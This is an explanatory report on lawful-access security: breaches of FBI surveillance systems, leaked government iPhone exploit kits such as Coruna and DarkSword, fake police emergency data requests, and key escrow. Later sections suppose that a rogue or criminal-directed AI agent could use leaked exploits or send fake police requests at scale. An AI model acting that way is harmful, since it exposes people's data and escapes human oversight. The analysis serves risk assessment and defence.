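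A later Justice Department notice said the breach had exposed the phone numbers of surveillance targets, two people familiar with the notice told Nextgov/FCW. The department declared the breach a "major incident" under the federal computer security statute. The FBI confirmed that declaration and said the intruders had used a third party. The FBI also opened a criminal investigation, according to Bloomberg's *FBI Calls Breach of Sensitive Agency Networks a ‘Major Incident’* (2026).

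The Wall Street Journal reported that investigators suspected hackers linked to China. Nextgov/FCW could not confirm a link, and the FBI did not name a suspect in its statement. Andrew Garbarino, the Republican chairman of the House Homeland Security Committee, nevertheless described the breach as part of China's "continued targeting" of US government systems. China is a reasonable suspect, given what Salt Typhoon targeted two years earlier, but other countries would want the same data.

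Bloomberg described the network as one that the FBI uses to manage wiretaps and other surveillance. The notices to Congress describe it as a store of surveillance results. Carriers had already collected the metadata and passed it on. Nobody has reported that the intruders could have started their own taps. The network was part of the wider lawful access system, but it did not intercept communications itself.

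The contents of the FBI's system were still sensitive. An American prosecutor can get a pen register by certifying that the information is relevant to an investigation, which is much easier than meeting the conditions for a wiretap. Investigators can therefore use one before they have much evidence, so some of the numbers in the system may have belonged to people who had barely come under suspicion. Pen register results also show whom each target was in touch with. It is unclear whether the intruders took these results or only the targets' numbers.

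### FBI staff, the ATF and the crime database

On 22 September 2026, the news site 404 Media reported that the criminal group ShinyHunters claimed to hold data on almost all FBI agents and on people who had applied to join. The group gave the site a list of 5,000 supposed officials, and reporters verified parts of the list against other records. It included home addresses, phone numbers, job titles and, in some cases, spouses' names. The FBI said that the group claimed to have broken into the bureau's jobs website, but that the bureau did not yet know whether the data came from its own systems or a contractor's.

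*FBI Hack Exposed FBI's Own Hacking Unit* (Cox, 2026) reports three entries that mentioned the Remote Operations Unit, which develops the exploits and other tools the FBI uses to break into suspects' devices. Very little about the unit is public, so even three names could help a foreign service work out who makes these tools and whom to approach, threaten or hack. Cox does not report that the thieves took any of the tools.

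Sherman (2026), in *The FBI Data Breach Is a Counterintelligence Disaster*, compares the theft to handing a foreign adversary a gold mine. He also notes that the FBI had warned in May that ShinyHunters sometimes exaggerates its thefts to extort money. The claim to have data on nearly every agent may be exaggerated, but even the 5,000 entries alone would be damaging. Greig (2026), in *FBI reportedly facing second data breach involving National Crime Information Center*, reports that police later arrested several people, including a Canadian cybersecurity expert.

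The third FBI breach involved the National Crime Information Center (NCIC), a database that police forces across the United States use to share records on fugitives, missing people, criminal histories and stolen property. Greig's sources date the attack to Thursday 19 November 2026. The FBI declined to comment, and the extent of the damage was unclear two days later, when ABC News published *FBI investigating apparent hack of a key criminal justice information database* (2026). *Latest hack of FBI puts personal records at risk* (Sabin, 2026) lists anyone who has been arrested or reported missing among those potentially affected. Nobody has publicly identified the culprit.

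The jobs website and the NCIC were not interception systems, so neither breach is evidence about the security of wiretaps. At most, a criminal could learn from the NCIC that there was a warrant out for him. A breach at the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) had more in common with the one in February. Greig also reports that in August 2026 a ransomware attack hit an ATF system that contained information about the targets of the agency's investigations. The ATF called it a "major incident" too. Ransomware gangs usually want money, so the attackers may not have known or cared what the system contained.

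### The value of knowing who is being watched

A spy service that sees one of its agents' phone numbers on a stolen list knows the other side has found him. John Fokker, a former Dutch police official who now works for the security company Trellix, told Nextgov/FCW that such data would show a service whom to cut ties with or bring home. The service could also leave the agent in place and have him say misleading things on the phone. A list of numbers takes far less work to use than recordings, which somebody has to listen to and translate.

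Officials told The New York Times that the Salt Typhoon list almost certainly showed China which of its spies the United States had identified "and which they have missed". The second claim is more doubtful, because China could tell which spies had been missed only if the list was close to complete. Much American surveillance of suspected spies takes place under the foreign-intelligence law. If the hackers never reached the systems used for that surveillance, an agent whose number was missing from the list could still have been under surveillance.

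Phone numbers alone do not identify people, but the officials thought Salt Typhoon could probably combine them with location data to build a detailed picture of who was under surveillance. Call records can also expose secret relationships, even without a wiretap list. After the hack, the FBI told its field offices to check whether their informants had been compromised, because an agent who repeatedly called an informant from a bureau phone would have left a suspicious pattern in the carrier's records. The offices were to give informants new phones or cover stories if necessary. Carriers keep these records for billing and would have them even if the law did not require a wiretap function.

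A stolen list also goes out of date. The average US criminal wiretap lasts less than two months, so most of the taps on a list copied in January would have ended by summer. The list would still show which past operations had been detected, but an intelligence service that wants to warn its agents in time needs continued access. That may be one reason these hackers worked so hard to stay in the networks.

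China's interest in such lists seems to go back at least to the intrusion that Google announced in January 2010. Google said that hackers in China had stolen some of its intellectual property and tried to read the email of Chinese human rights activists, but it did not mention surveillance orders. In May 2013 The Washington Post reported, citing current and former US officials, that the hackers had also reached a database with years of information about court-ordered surveillance of Google's users. The officials suspected the hackers wanted to find out which Chinese agents in the United States were under investigation. A month earlier, a Microsoft executive had said that hackers had also looked for accounts under wiretap orders at his company, but he later said he had not been citing specific findings.

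The Google report relies on unnamed officials, as do the most important claims about Salt Typhoon. If the report is right, it weakens the argument that CALEA is to blame for the theft of target lists, because CALEA has never required Google to build a wiretap function into its email service. Google had records worth stealing because it answered court orders, and any company that does so needs to keep track of whose data it has handed over.

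## What happens when hacking tools made for governments escape?

Hacking tools like those of the FBI's Remote Operations Unit have leaked before. A thief can copy one without the owner noticing, and people without the skill to write it can then use it.

The best-known case is EternalBlue, a Microsoft Windows exploit that the NSA developed and, according to The Washington Post, used for more than five years. In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published it online. Nextgov's *Potential US-built hacking tools obtained by foreign spies and cybercriminals, research says* (2026) links EternalBlue to two attacks soon afterward, WannaCry by North Korea and NotPetya by hackers connected with Russia. WannaCry locked files on computers around the world and demanded payment, and English hospitals had to cancel thousands of appointments. NotPetya destroyed data at companies far outside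 Ukraine, its apparent target, and a former White House official put the damage at about $10 billion.

Microsoft had released a fix in March 2017, reportedly after a warning from the NSA, but many organisations had not installed it. The flaw was Microsoft's mistake, and somebody else might have found it. Still, Microsoft couldn't fix it while the NSA kept it secret, and the attackers obtained an exploit they might not have been able to build themselves. In this case a government's hacking tool clearly added to the risk for everyone else. US officials argue, perhaps correctly, that such tools are essential to national defence.

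### Coruna's three known users

Modern phones have several layers of protection, so an intruder usually needs a chain of exploits that get through them one after another. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) describes an iPhone hacking kit with 23 exploits in five complete chains. Together, the chains covered versions of iOS, the iPhone's operating system, released from September 2019 to December 2023.

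Google's researchers first saw parts of the kit in February 2025, when a customer of a surveillance company was using it in what Google calls highly targeted operations. Google named neither the customer nor the company. That summer the researchers found the same kit on many hacked Ukrainian websites, including those of local businesses and suppliers of industrial equipment. The hackers, whom Google suspects of spying for Russia, attacked only selected iPhone users in one area. By the end of the year a criminal group operating from China was running the kit on a very large number of fake websites, mostly about finance, which attacked vulnerable iPhones wherever the visitor was. *Cybercriminals are increasingly infecting regular people with spyware* (Smalley, 2026) reports that criminals used the kit to help steal cryptocurrency from more than 42,000 devices.

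The criminals once carelessly put up a test version of the kit in which the developers' internal names were still readable. From those names, Google learned that the developers had probably called the kit Coruna.

Once the kit had opened a phone, it loaded a program that searched for cryptocurrency wallets and for notes containing phrases such as "bank account". Surveillance companies don't usually collect such data, so the thieves had probably added the program themselves or bought it elsewhere. It logged its progress in Chinese, and Google thought an AI language model might have written some of the comments. Because others had already done the hard part by writing the exploits, the thieves needed only fairly ordinary programming, perhaps with AI's help, to turn a spying tool into a tool for theft. Coruna's later users could get by with knowing much less about iPhones than the Athens intruders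 had to know about the inner workings of a phone exchange.

Google does not know how the kit passed from one group to the next, but suspects a busy market in second-hand exploits. Alternatively, one broker may have supplied all three groups, or one group may have copied the kit from another. Google's researchers recovered the complete kit from the criminals' websites, so a capable rival could presumably have recovered it from an earlier user.

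### Was Coruna American?

The kit's developers documented their work thoroughly, in native-level English. Rocky Cole, a co-founder of the phone security company iVerify, which also analysed the kit, told a webinar that it was "very likely" developed by or for the US government. Later in the webinar he was more cautious and called an American origin "a good bet, though certainly not a sure bet", according to Nextgov.

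More direct evidence comes from a TechCrunch article quoted in Schneier on Security's *Possible US Government iPhone Hacking Tool Leaked* (2026). Two former employees of L3Harris, a US defence contractor, told TechCrunch that its hacking division, Trenchant, had developed at least part of Coruna. Both knew about the company's iPhone tools and spoke anonymously.

Another clue is that two of Coruna's exploits use the same flaws as Operation Triangulation, a hacking campaign against iPhones that the Russian security company Kaspersky discovered in 2023 and that Russian officials blamed on the NSA. The overlap is not strong evidence, because two teams can find the same flaw independently, and anyone could study these flaws once they were public. The Russian officials' accusation is also unproven.

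At least part of the kit therefore seems likely to be American in origin. The main evidence for this comes from the two former employees, as Google's report does not name a maker.

### Peter Williams and the Russian broker

One leak of code from Trenchant, which sells its exploits only to the US government and its allies, is well documented because the man who took the code confessed. Peter Williams, an Australian, had worked for his country's signals intelligence agency before he joined one of the firms that later became Trenchant. In April 2022, using the name John Taylor, he contacted Operation Zero, a Russian broker that buys exploits and resells them to customers including the Russian government. Over the next three years he sold it eight exploit components.

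Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer Sentenced* gives the fullest account of the case. Trenchant kept its code on a network not connected to the internet, but Williams had legitimate access and copied the code onto a portable drive. In October 2024 he became the company's general manager. That month Trenchant learned that a foreign broker had some of its code, and it put Williams in charge of the person running the internal inquiry. The inquiry concluded that the only person who had compromised the secure network was a former employee who had broken the rules on internet use. Williams signed his last contract in June 2025, already knowing that the FBI was investigating the theft and wanted to talk to him. He confessed later that summer, after agents showed him their evidence.

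On 24 February 2026 a federal judge in Washington sentenced Williams to 87 months in prison. According to the Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*, he admitted that the thefts had cost the company $35 million. The basis for that figure is unclear. Zero Day reports that Williams himself gave an estimate of about $35 million when the FBI confronted him, referring to at least two of the tools but not necessarily all eight. Before sentencing, his lawyer complained that the defence had had little chance to question the company's claims about its losses.

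Williams earned far less than $35 million. His contracts promised him more than $4 million, and court documents record upfront payments of a little over $1.3 million. The gap is not necessarily suspicious, because the sales could hurt Trenchant even though it still had its own copies. It could no longer assure customers that nobody else had the code, and a software maker is more likely to notice an exploit that several groups are using. Prosecutors accused neither Trenchant nor L3Harris of wrongdoing, according to CyberScoop's *Ex-L3Harris executive sentenced to 87 months in prison for selling zero-day exploits*.

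Williams soon lost control of the code too. He discovered that a South Korean broker was using code he had written and sold to Operation Zero, which suggests that the Russians were reselling it. He sold them at least one more tool anyway. The US Treasury placed sanctions on Operation Zero on the day of the sentencing and said that the company had resold stolen tools to "at least one unauthorized user", but did not identify the user. One of the people under sanctions is a suspected member of Trickbot, a criminal gang that has attacked American hospitals, so Operation Zero's associates apparently included people with no connection to espionage.

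### What links Williams to Coruna?

Williams stole from Trenchant, which reportedly made part of Coruna. He sold to a broker that serves the Russian government, and a suspected Russian espionage group was using Coruna by the summer of 2025. For these reasons, people have connected the theft to Coruna. Smalley writes that Coruna has been "directly tied" to Williams's actions.

That wording is too strong for the evidence she gives. The Justice Department's announcement does not name the tools Williams sold or mention Coruna, and Google's report mentions neither Williams nor Trenchant. The numbers are also inconclusive. Williams sold eight components and Coruna has 23 exploits, so if each component was a single exploit, he could not have supplied the whole kit. But a component could include several exploits, and one of his contracts was worth $2 million, which might have bought much more than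 one.

The order of events also doesn't quite fit the theory that Operation Zero was the source. Google first saw Coruna used by a surveillance company's customer, and then by suspected Russian spies. Operation Zero may have sold the kit to the surveillance company first, or the Russians may have used it for months before Google noticed. Coruna could also have leaked from one of Trenchant's legitimate customers, or from a different employee.

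Williams is a plausible source for part of Coruna, and no other named person is a better candidate. But the claim depends on two anonymous former employees and circumstantial evidence. The court heard some of the evidence about the stolen tools in a closed session, so the US government may know whether he was the source and have chosen not to publish it.

### DarkSword

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Proliferation of DarkSword* (2026), published two weeks after Google's Coruna report, describes a newer exploit chain for iPhones running iOS 18.4 to 18.7. Since November 2025, several surveillance companies and suspected state-backed groups had used it against people in Saudi Arabia, Turkey, Malaysia and Ukraine. The attacks in Turkey and Malaysia involved customers of PARS Defense, a Turkish surveillance company. The attackers in Ukraine were the same suspected Russian group that had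 used Coruna, so the group had obtained two advanced iPhone kits in less than a year.

Some of DarkSword's users clearly did not write it. The hackers who targeted Saudis made mistakes in the part of the program that matches the exploit to the victim's version of iOS, and an update they added in November did not account for an iOS version Apple had released two months earlier. Google inferred that someone may have written the update months before these hackers got it or used it.

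Unlike Coruna, DarkSword included exploits that were still zero-days when attackers used them, so even people who kept their iPhones up to date could have been victims. Its origins are also less clear. It is a tool for governments in the sense that surveillance companies sell mainly to them, but there is no public evidence that it was stolen from a state agency or a contractor like Trenchant. DarkSword is therefore better evidence that exploits escape from the commercial trade than that they escape from the United States.

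Google told Apple about the flaws in late 2025. Apple had fixed all of them by the release of iOS 26.3, and most of them earlier.

### Prices, patches and the second-hand market

Williams's contracts show how the exploit trade handles the risk that a product will stop working. A typical contract promised him one payment after the buyer confirmed that the code worked, and more if it kept working. He signed his first, for about $240,000, in 2022. In his last, the buyer agreed to pay $300,000 at once and $100,000 on each of two later dates. In another case, he agreed to provide at least three months of support for $10,000 a month, because a seller can sometimes adjust an exploit to survive an update.

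An exploit usually loses value when the software's maker releases a patch, an update that removes the flaw. After that, the exploit works only on devices without the patch. The loss is greatest for a spy service that wants to read one particular person's messages, because it can't count on that person's phone being out of date. A criminal who wants money can use any vulnerable phone. If one phone in twenty is out of date, a thief who can reach a million phones still has 50,000 targets.

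This probably explains much of Coruna's history. Its newest chain worked up to iOS 17.2.1, and in January 2024 Apple fixed a flaw that the chain depended on. Google first saw the kit thirteen months later, so every attack it recorded was against phones that had missed at least a year of updates. The attackers had also become less and less selective about their victims. The kit's makers presumably did not write 23 exploits for flaws that Apple had already fixed, so it may have had an earlier, more exclusive period of use that no outsider has seen.

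No price for a second-hand copy of Coruna is public, but it was presumably far below the $2 million that Operation Zero agreed to pay for a single one of Williams's tools. The Chinese group used the kit openly on fake websites, where researchers were bound to find it, and hackers don't take that risk with a fresh zero-day.

### Old exploits on old phones

Neither kit works on an iPhone with the latest version of iOS, but many iPhones don't have it. Some owners put off updates or dislike a new design, and the oldest models can't run the newest versions. Apple also releases some fixes for older versions. For example, it fixed the flaw in Coruna's newest chain in iOS 17 and in an update to iOS 16. These fixes help only if the owner installs them. When researchers announced DarkSword in March 2026, hundreds of millions of iPhones were running the affected versions, according to SiliconANGLE's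 *Researchers discover zero-day DarkSword exploit chain in iOS 18* (2026). The number of victims is certainly much smaller.

Both kits leaked widely over the rest of 2026. *MoldyRoost* (Roshan and Stein, 2026) describes a criminal operation that bought online advertisements and used them to attack iPhones with kits from the Coruna and DarkSword families, which others had written. Roshan and Stein work for Confiant, a company that investigates malicious advertising. Between May and November, they linked the operation to more than 480 web domains and found that it had targeted over 47 countries.

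On 16 November attackers tampered with Optimizely, a service that many companies use to test changes to their websites. Through it, visitors to the sites of 178 organisations, including the BBC, CNN and the bank HSBC, received malicious code, according to *World's Largest Brands Infected With Malware Via Optimizely* (Helme, 2026). The code did different things to different visitors. *Hijacked Optimizely Scripts Served Card Skimmer and iOS Exploit Kits to CNN* (The Hacker News, 2026) lists programs that steal card details and divert cryptocurrency payments, as well as the iPhone exploit kits.

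Two weeks later WhatsApp announced that it would require everyone with a vulnerable version of iOS to update, even if it had seen no sign of an attack on their phone. Telegram's chief executive, Pavel Durov, had warned a few days earlier that hackers were attacking iPhone users "on a massive scale". Neither company named the tools, but the warnings probably concern kits like Coruna and DarkSword, according to The Hacker News' *WhatsApp to Force iPhone Users to Update iOS as Website-Based Malware Attacks* (2026).

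The number of victims is uncertain. In its 2026 report, iVerify found 1.07 infections per thousand scans that consumers ran with its free checks, and 0.7 per thousand at companies, which tend to enforce updates. It attributed about three quarters of the infections to criminals using Coruna or DarkSword, and the rest to commercial spyware such as Pegasus, which its maker sells only to governments. The rate can't be applied to all iPhones, because these figures come from people who chose to have their phones checked, and iVerify sells phone security, so it benefits from alarming results. The breakdown is more informative than the rate. In December 2024, when many of its users were prominent people with reason to expect spies, iVerify had reported 2.5 Pegasus infections per thousand devices, but by 2026 it attributed most of the infections it found to criminals.

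Victims may also be less likely to hear about these attacks than about government spying. Apple notifies people when it believes state-backed attackers or commercial spyware have targeted them. *Spyware attacks trend toward hitting just about anyone* (Starks, 2026) reports that iVerify knew of no one with a phone infected by Coruna or DarkSword who had received such a notice. Apple may be looking mainly for well-known spyware, as iVerify suggests, or it may not intend its notices to cover ordinary theft.

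These exploits suit AI agents better than most lawful access does, because they work remotely and an agent using one would not need a carrier employee, court order or forged identity. But the campaigns of 2026 were already reaching people in dozens of countries with bought advertisements and conventional software, so an agent directed by criminals might mainly save them some labour. An agent that could find new flaws by itself would have less use for a leaked kit, except as an easy way into old phones.

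### Tools that need the phone in hand

Forensic extraction tools also rely on exploits, but someone usually has to connect the phone to them. A software agent would need a human accomplice with the device, which makes these tools far less useful to it and rules out campaigns like those with Coruna. The documented problems with these tools mostly involve police misuse and the tools' own security.

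The best-documented misuse is in Serbia. *A Digital Prison* (Amnesty International, 2024) found that Serbian police and intelligence officers had used tools from the Israeli company Cellebrite to unlock the phones of journalists and activists, and had then installed spyware on some of the phones. One journalist, Slaviša Milanov, handed over his phone during what seemed to be a routine traffic stop, and Amnesty's technicians later found traces of both the Cellebrite tool and the spyware on it. The Serbian police rejected the report and said they used the tool as other forces do. In February 2025 Cellebrite said it had stopped the customers concerned from using its products. Days later Amnesty reported that someone had used a Cellebrite zero-day exploit to unlock a student protester's phone.

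The Serbian police were paying customers, so no tool had escaped. The case is still relevant to remote attackers because of the spyware. Officers needed the phone only once, to unlock it and install the program, and could then collect data from a distance. Anyone who broke into the computers that received this data could have collected it too.

The tools themselves can be hacked. In April 2021 Moxie Marlinspike, who then ran the messaging app Signal, wrote that he had obtained a Cellebrite kit and found that its software lacked standard protections. He showed that a phone under examination could take over the police computer examining it and alter the reports stored there, including reports about other phones. Signal had a grudge against Cellebrite, which had recently advertised that it could extract Signal messages. Marlinspike did not report that anyone had tampered with real evidence,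 and Cellebrite soon released an update. Still, the finding suggests that companies whose products exploit security flaws don't always look for flaws in their own software. It is also awkward for prosecutors, who need courts to trust the reports these tools produce.

Second-hand forensic tools also turn up for sale. In 2019 Forbes found used Cellebrite devices on eBay for as little as $100. A researcher who bought some of them found information about the phones that police had searched. These case records were still valuable, although the exploits on the devices had by then lost most of their value, much as Coruna's had.

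GrayKey, an American rival to Cellebrite's tools, has had a smaller leak. In 2018 its maker, Grayshift, admitted that a customer's unit had briefly been visible from the internet and that someone had copied part of its interface code. The company said the code was not sensitive. Grayshift merged with another forensics company, Magnet Forensics, in 2023, and police forces still use GrayKey. In November 2024, 404 Media published leaked documents showing that GrayKey could get only partial data from recent iPhones running the first releases of iOS 18. The documents predate iOS 26, so they do not show how much data GrayKey can get from iPhones running it.

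## Can an impostor obtain data by posing as the police?

Impostors have obtained customer data from Apple, Meta, Discord and Verizon by sending fake emergency data requests. The companies' own staff looked up the data and sent it, so the impostors didn't need to use an exploit, have the customer's phone or break into the companies.

### Why companies answer quickly

Emergency data requests rely on an exception in US law. A provider may hand over account records, and even message contents, if it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury and that disclosure can't wait.

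Most emergency data requests are probably real. Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook, said that police use them in life-threatening emergencies every day, according to Malwarebytes' *Hackers fool major tech companies into handing over data* (2022). In the second half of 2023, Verizon received more than 127,000 police demands for customer data, including over 36,000 emergency requests, or about 200 emergency requests a day. KrebsOnSecurity, a news site run by the journalist Brian Krebs, reports that Verizon provided records in about 90% of all cases. The rate for emergency requests could be higher or lower, although *Fraudulent emergency data requests*, a guide from Kodex, which runs a portal for police requests, applies the 90% to them alone.

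The United States has about 18,000 police organisations, according to Route Fifty's *Compromised Email Behind Fake Emergency Data Requests* (2022), and foreign forces send requests too. The employee who handles a request may never have heard of the officer or the department. If the employee refuses a real request, somebody may die within hours and the company will have to explain why, whereas the company may never find out that a request it granted was fake. This gives staff a reason to lean towards sending the data.

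### Lapsus$ and the trade in fake requests

Lapsus$ was a loosely organised hacking group, with several teenage members, that attacked dozens of well-known companies and government agencies in 2021 and 2022. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel of officials and security experts, reports in its *Review of the Attacks Associated with Lapsus$ and Related Threat Groups* (2023) that the group used fake emergency requests as one way to collect personal details about its victims. It used those details to take over the victims' phone numbers and then their online accounts, on the way to larger break-ins. The Board also found that other groups were abusing the same process, which "is not standardized across the industry" and often includes no way to authenticate the sender.

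Other impostors wanted the data so they could hurt the people it described. A Bloomberg report, published in the South China Morning Post as *US tech giants duped into giving up data*, said they used it to target specific women and minors, and in some cases to pressure them into making sexual material.

On 4 November 2024, the FBI warned companies about fraudulent emergency data requests. Its *Easy Access to Information for Conducting Fraudulent Emergency Data Requests* (2024) reports that criminals had been posting about these requests more often on their forums since August. They were probably sending the requests from hacked email accounts belonging to US and foreign government bodies. One seller claimed to control accounts from more than 25 countries, and another offered lessons for $100. KrebsOnSecurity found a seller who charged $1,000 to $3,000 for each successful request and promised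 refunds for failures.

Much of this evidence comes from criminals' advertisements, which may exaggerate, and the notice does not estimate how many fake requests succeed. In one attempt it describes, PayPal rejected a forged request that cited a child trafficking investigation and included a case number.

Kodex told KrebsOnSecurity that it had processed 1,597 emergency requests in the previous twelve months and that 485 of them, about 30%, had failed a second round of checks. A genuine officer in a hurry can also fail a check, so 30% is not necessarily the share of requests that were fraudulent. Kodex handled far fewer emergency requests in a year than Verizon received in six months, so its failure rate may not apply elsewhere.

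### Prosecutions and newer cases

Prosecutors have taken a few offenders to court. In 2025 a federal court in Brooklyn sentenced Sagar Steven Singh to 27 months in prison and Nicholas Ceraolo to 25. Both belonged to ViLE, a group that collected people's personal information and demanded money to keep it off a public website. *Two Men Sentenced to Prison for Aggravated Identity Theft* (Dissent, 2025) is a blog repost of the prosecutors' announcement.

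According to the U.S. Department of Justice, Ceraolo got into a Bangladeshi police official's email account in early 2022 and posed as an officer in messages to American social media companies. He told one company that a subscriber had taken part in "child extortion" and threatened Bangladeshi officials, and the company gave him the subscriber's address, email address and telephone number. Ceraolo and Singh also used an American officer's stolen password to enter a Drug Enforcement Administration portal, which KrebsOnSecurity says draws on 16 federal databases. Singh then threatened to harm a victim's family unless the victim gave him passwords to Instagram accounts.

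In 2023, a man who stalked a Verizon customer allegedly obtained her address and phone logs by emailing the company as a police officer, from an address that plainly did not belong to any government. He threatened her and then drove, armed with a knife, to where he believed she lived, according to Slashdot's *Verizon Gave Phone Data To Armed Stalker Who Posed As Cop*.

In September 2025 US prosecutors charged a British teenager, Thalha Jubair, over at least 120 intrusions that they attribute to the criminal group Scattered Spider. The U.S. Department of Justice's *United Kingdom National Charged in Connection with Multiple Cyber Attacks* puts the ransom payments at $115 million or more. The news report *US government charges British teenager* says prosecutors allege that in January 2025 Jubair and others contacted the federal courts' help desk and gained access to three accounts, including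 a magistrate judge's. They allegedly searched for information about Scattered Spider and used one account to send a financial company an emergency request for customer data. If the allegation is true, these criminals wanted to find out what investigators knew about them, much as Chinese intelligence apparently did when Salt Typhoon took the wiretap list.

KrebsOnSecurity (2025) links Jubair to an online identity under which someone began selling fake emergency requests in April 2021. The site's evidence includes leaked Lapsus$ chats, which may not have been tested in court.

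### Less skill, and less data

Somebody who sends a fake request only needs to persuade one employee, whereas the intruders in Athens rewrote the software of running telephone exchanges and the Salt Typhoon hackers spent months inside carriers' networks. Excellent technical security doesn't help a company if its staff believe an email from a hacked police account. In effect, the company relies on the security of every police force whose emails it trusts. Matt Donahue, the former FBI agent who founded Kodex, told KrebsOnSecurity that over nine months he had alerted CISA more than a dozen times to hacked US government email addresses that the agency did not know about.

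An impostor also gets less from a fake request than from a wiretap function. A wiretap function can copy anyone's calls as they happen, whereas a fake request usually yields stored account details about one customer, whom the impostor must already have in mind. It does not reveal whom the police are investigating. It also leaves the company with a written record that investigators can trace if they later learn of the fraud. Fake requests are therefore a poor substitute for access to a carrier if a spy service wants to follow many people for years, but a home address may be all that a stalker or an extortionist needs.

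### Would AI make impostors more convincing?

The whole exchange can take place in writing, which suits an AI agent much better than unlocking a seized phone does. A person could direct an agent to do it. A rogue agent could also do it, but details about individuals would mainly be useful if it wanted to pressure or impersonate someone.

It is unclear whether anyone has used AI this way. The frauds of 2021 and early 2022 predate ChatGPT. The FBI's 2024 notice does not mention AI, and neither does the prosecutors' announcement about ViLE. These facts are weak evidence about whether it happens now, partly because the notice is two years old and partly because a company that receives a well-written email usually can't tell who or what wrote it.

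Fluent text would weaken some of the checks companies use now. The FBI advises them to look for doctored logos and signatures, and for legal references that don't fit the country the request supposedly comes from. A forger who knows little about another country's police is likely to get such references wrong, and a good language model would make fewer of these mistakes. But the Verizon stalker was unconvincing and still got the data he wanted, so better writing may not raise the success rate much at companies that check carelessly.

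The more serious risk seems to be that agents could make many more attempts. One person can write only so many plausible requests and answer only so many follow-up questions in a day, while an agent could correspond with many companies at once. Each company would see only its own exchange with a sender it had no history with, so none would see the whole pattern.

Impostors are limited mainly by the supply of police accounts. Kodex's guide says that a verified police email account sells for about $1,000. A language model can't replace one, so AI that only writes the request would leave impostors with the more expensive step of getting an account. AI could help more with stealing accounts. Donahue says that criminals get most of them through malware and phishing (tricking people with deceptive messages), and language models write persuasive messages well.

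Generated voices could help with the same step. The Record reports that in nearly all the attacks in the Jubair complaint, the hackers phoned a help desk and asked for a password reset. A voice generator could let people who are bad at such calls make them, or let an agent make many of them. Many criminals already pose as officials by telephone. The FBI's *Scammers Impersonating Law Enforcement and Government Officials in Fraud Schemes* (2026) counts nearly 61,000 complaints and more than $1.6 billion in losses between January 2025 and July 2026. These figures cover fraud against the public, not fake requests to companies, but they suggest that criminals would buy a tool for sounding like a police officer.

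### Checks and their cost in an emergency

The simplest check is to call back, which Stamos recommended in 2022, according to Android Authority. The FBI advises companies with doubts to contact both the sender and the authority the request claims to come from. Contacting the authority is important because a reply to a hacked account goes to the thief. A cloned voice is little help to an impostor if the company looks up the police station's number itself and someone else answers. The call may take only a few minutes if the station answers and a colleague can vouch for the officer, but it could take far longer at night, in a foreign language, or when the officer is out looking for a missing child.

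Stamos also wanted companies to push police towards dedicated portals, where it is easier to notice that someone has taken over an account. Kodex says it has verified 15,000 agencies and 150,000 investigators, whose behaviour it can follow across all the companies that use its service. It gives officers something like a credit rating, which rises as they send valid requests. This should work well for a big-city detective who sends requests every week, but an officer in a small force dealing with its first kidnapping in years has no such history and may not have an account. The company receiving the request can make that officer register first, which takes time in an emergency, or accept an email, which an impostor could also send.

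Criminals have also targeted the portals. In September 2025 Google found that somebody had created a fraudulent account in its portal for police requests. A group calling itself Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters had posted a screenshot, according to TechRadar's *Google confirms hackers created their own account in sensitive law enforcement portal*. Google disabled the account and said nobody had used it to request or see any data, according to Abrams's *Google confirms fraudulent account created in law enforcement portal*. In February 2026 a seller advertised a police account on Kodex's portal for $2,000, according to Dataminr's *Illicit Sale of US Police Department Accounts and Kodex Global Access*.

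An account for sale doesn't prove that a buyer could get data with it. Donahue said in 2024 that having a Kodex account did not mean a user could send anything, and the company had suspended nearly 4,000 police users in a year. Kodex and Dataminr both sell security services, which gives Kodex a reason to praise portals and Dataminr a reason to stress the threat. A portal shared by many companies also creates a new risk. If it stores their police requests together, an intruder could learn about the investigations behind all of those requests.

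Another option is a digital signature, which lets the recipient check that a message came from the holder of a particular secret key. The Cyber Safety Review Board suggested that companies look into standardised signatures for emergency requests. Three US senators, Ron Wyden, Thom Tillis and Sheldon Whitehouse, have proposed requiring signatures on court orders, but Kodex's guide says the bill has not passed. The bill would do little about fake emergencies, because an emergency request has no court order to sign. Extending signatures to emergency requests would mean giving keys to thousands of police forces and deciding what to do when an officer with a real emergency doesn't have one.

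The Board wanted companies to make fewer mistakes "in either direction", but stricter checks will tend to block more real requests along with the fake ones. Verizon's totals don't show how many of its 36,000 emergency requests were fake, or how many lives the real ones saved, so it is hard to say how much delay is worth accepting. Calling an independently found number seems reasonable for most requests, since it usually takes minutes and would probably have stopped both the stalker and Ceraolo.

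None of these checks would catch a genuine officer who lies about the reason for a request. In May 2026 a British court gave a former Leicestershire Police employee a six-month suspended sentence for obtaining data from Snapchat in 2022. His job was to request such data for investigations, and he had falsified an application about an account that was in contact with someone he knew. Leicestershire Police said he was the first member of police staff in the country to be convicted of this offence.

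## Can a government's key to encrypted data be kept safe, and will AI revive the demand for one?

A company can hand over only the data it can read, whether or not the officer asking for it is genuine. Signal, WhatsApp and Apple's iMessage use end-to-end encryption, which keeps the keys to a conversation on the participants' devices, so these companies can't read the messages. Exceptional access would give an authority a key as well. Computer scientists and police have argued since the 1990s whether anyone could keep such a key safe. Two developments in 2026 bear on the argument. AI companies made unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics that protects keys, and a well-known cryptographer warned that AI might fix so many software flaws that police could no longer hack phones.

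### A second copy of the key

In outline, a phone encrypts each message with a data key, a random number that it uses once. The recipient needs the data key too, so the sender's phone encrypts it with the recipient's public key. Anyone may know a public key, but only the matching private key, which stays on the recipient's phone, can decrypt the data key.

In the simplest kind of exceptional access, the sender's phone encrypts the data key a second time, with a public key that belongs to an authority, and attaches this second copy to the message. If the police intercept the message and have a warrant, they take the second copy to the authority, which uses its private key to recover the data key. Cryptographers call such arrangements key escrow. The mathematics is easy, and any program that sends one encrypted email to two people does much the same. Guarding the authority's private key for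 decades while using it every time a court asks is much harder.

Imagine a messaging service with a million users and an authority with one master key. A thief who copies that key can read every user's messages, including any he recorded before the theft. The authority still has its own copy, so it may not notice. If it does, it can issue a new key, but this protects only the messages people send after their phones install it.

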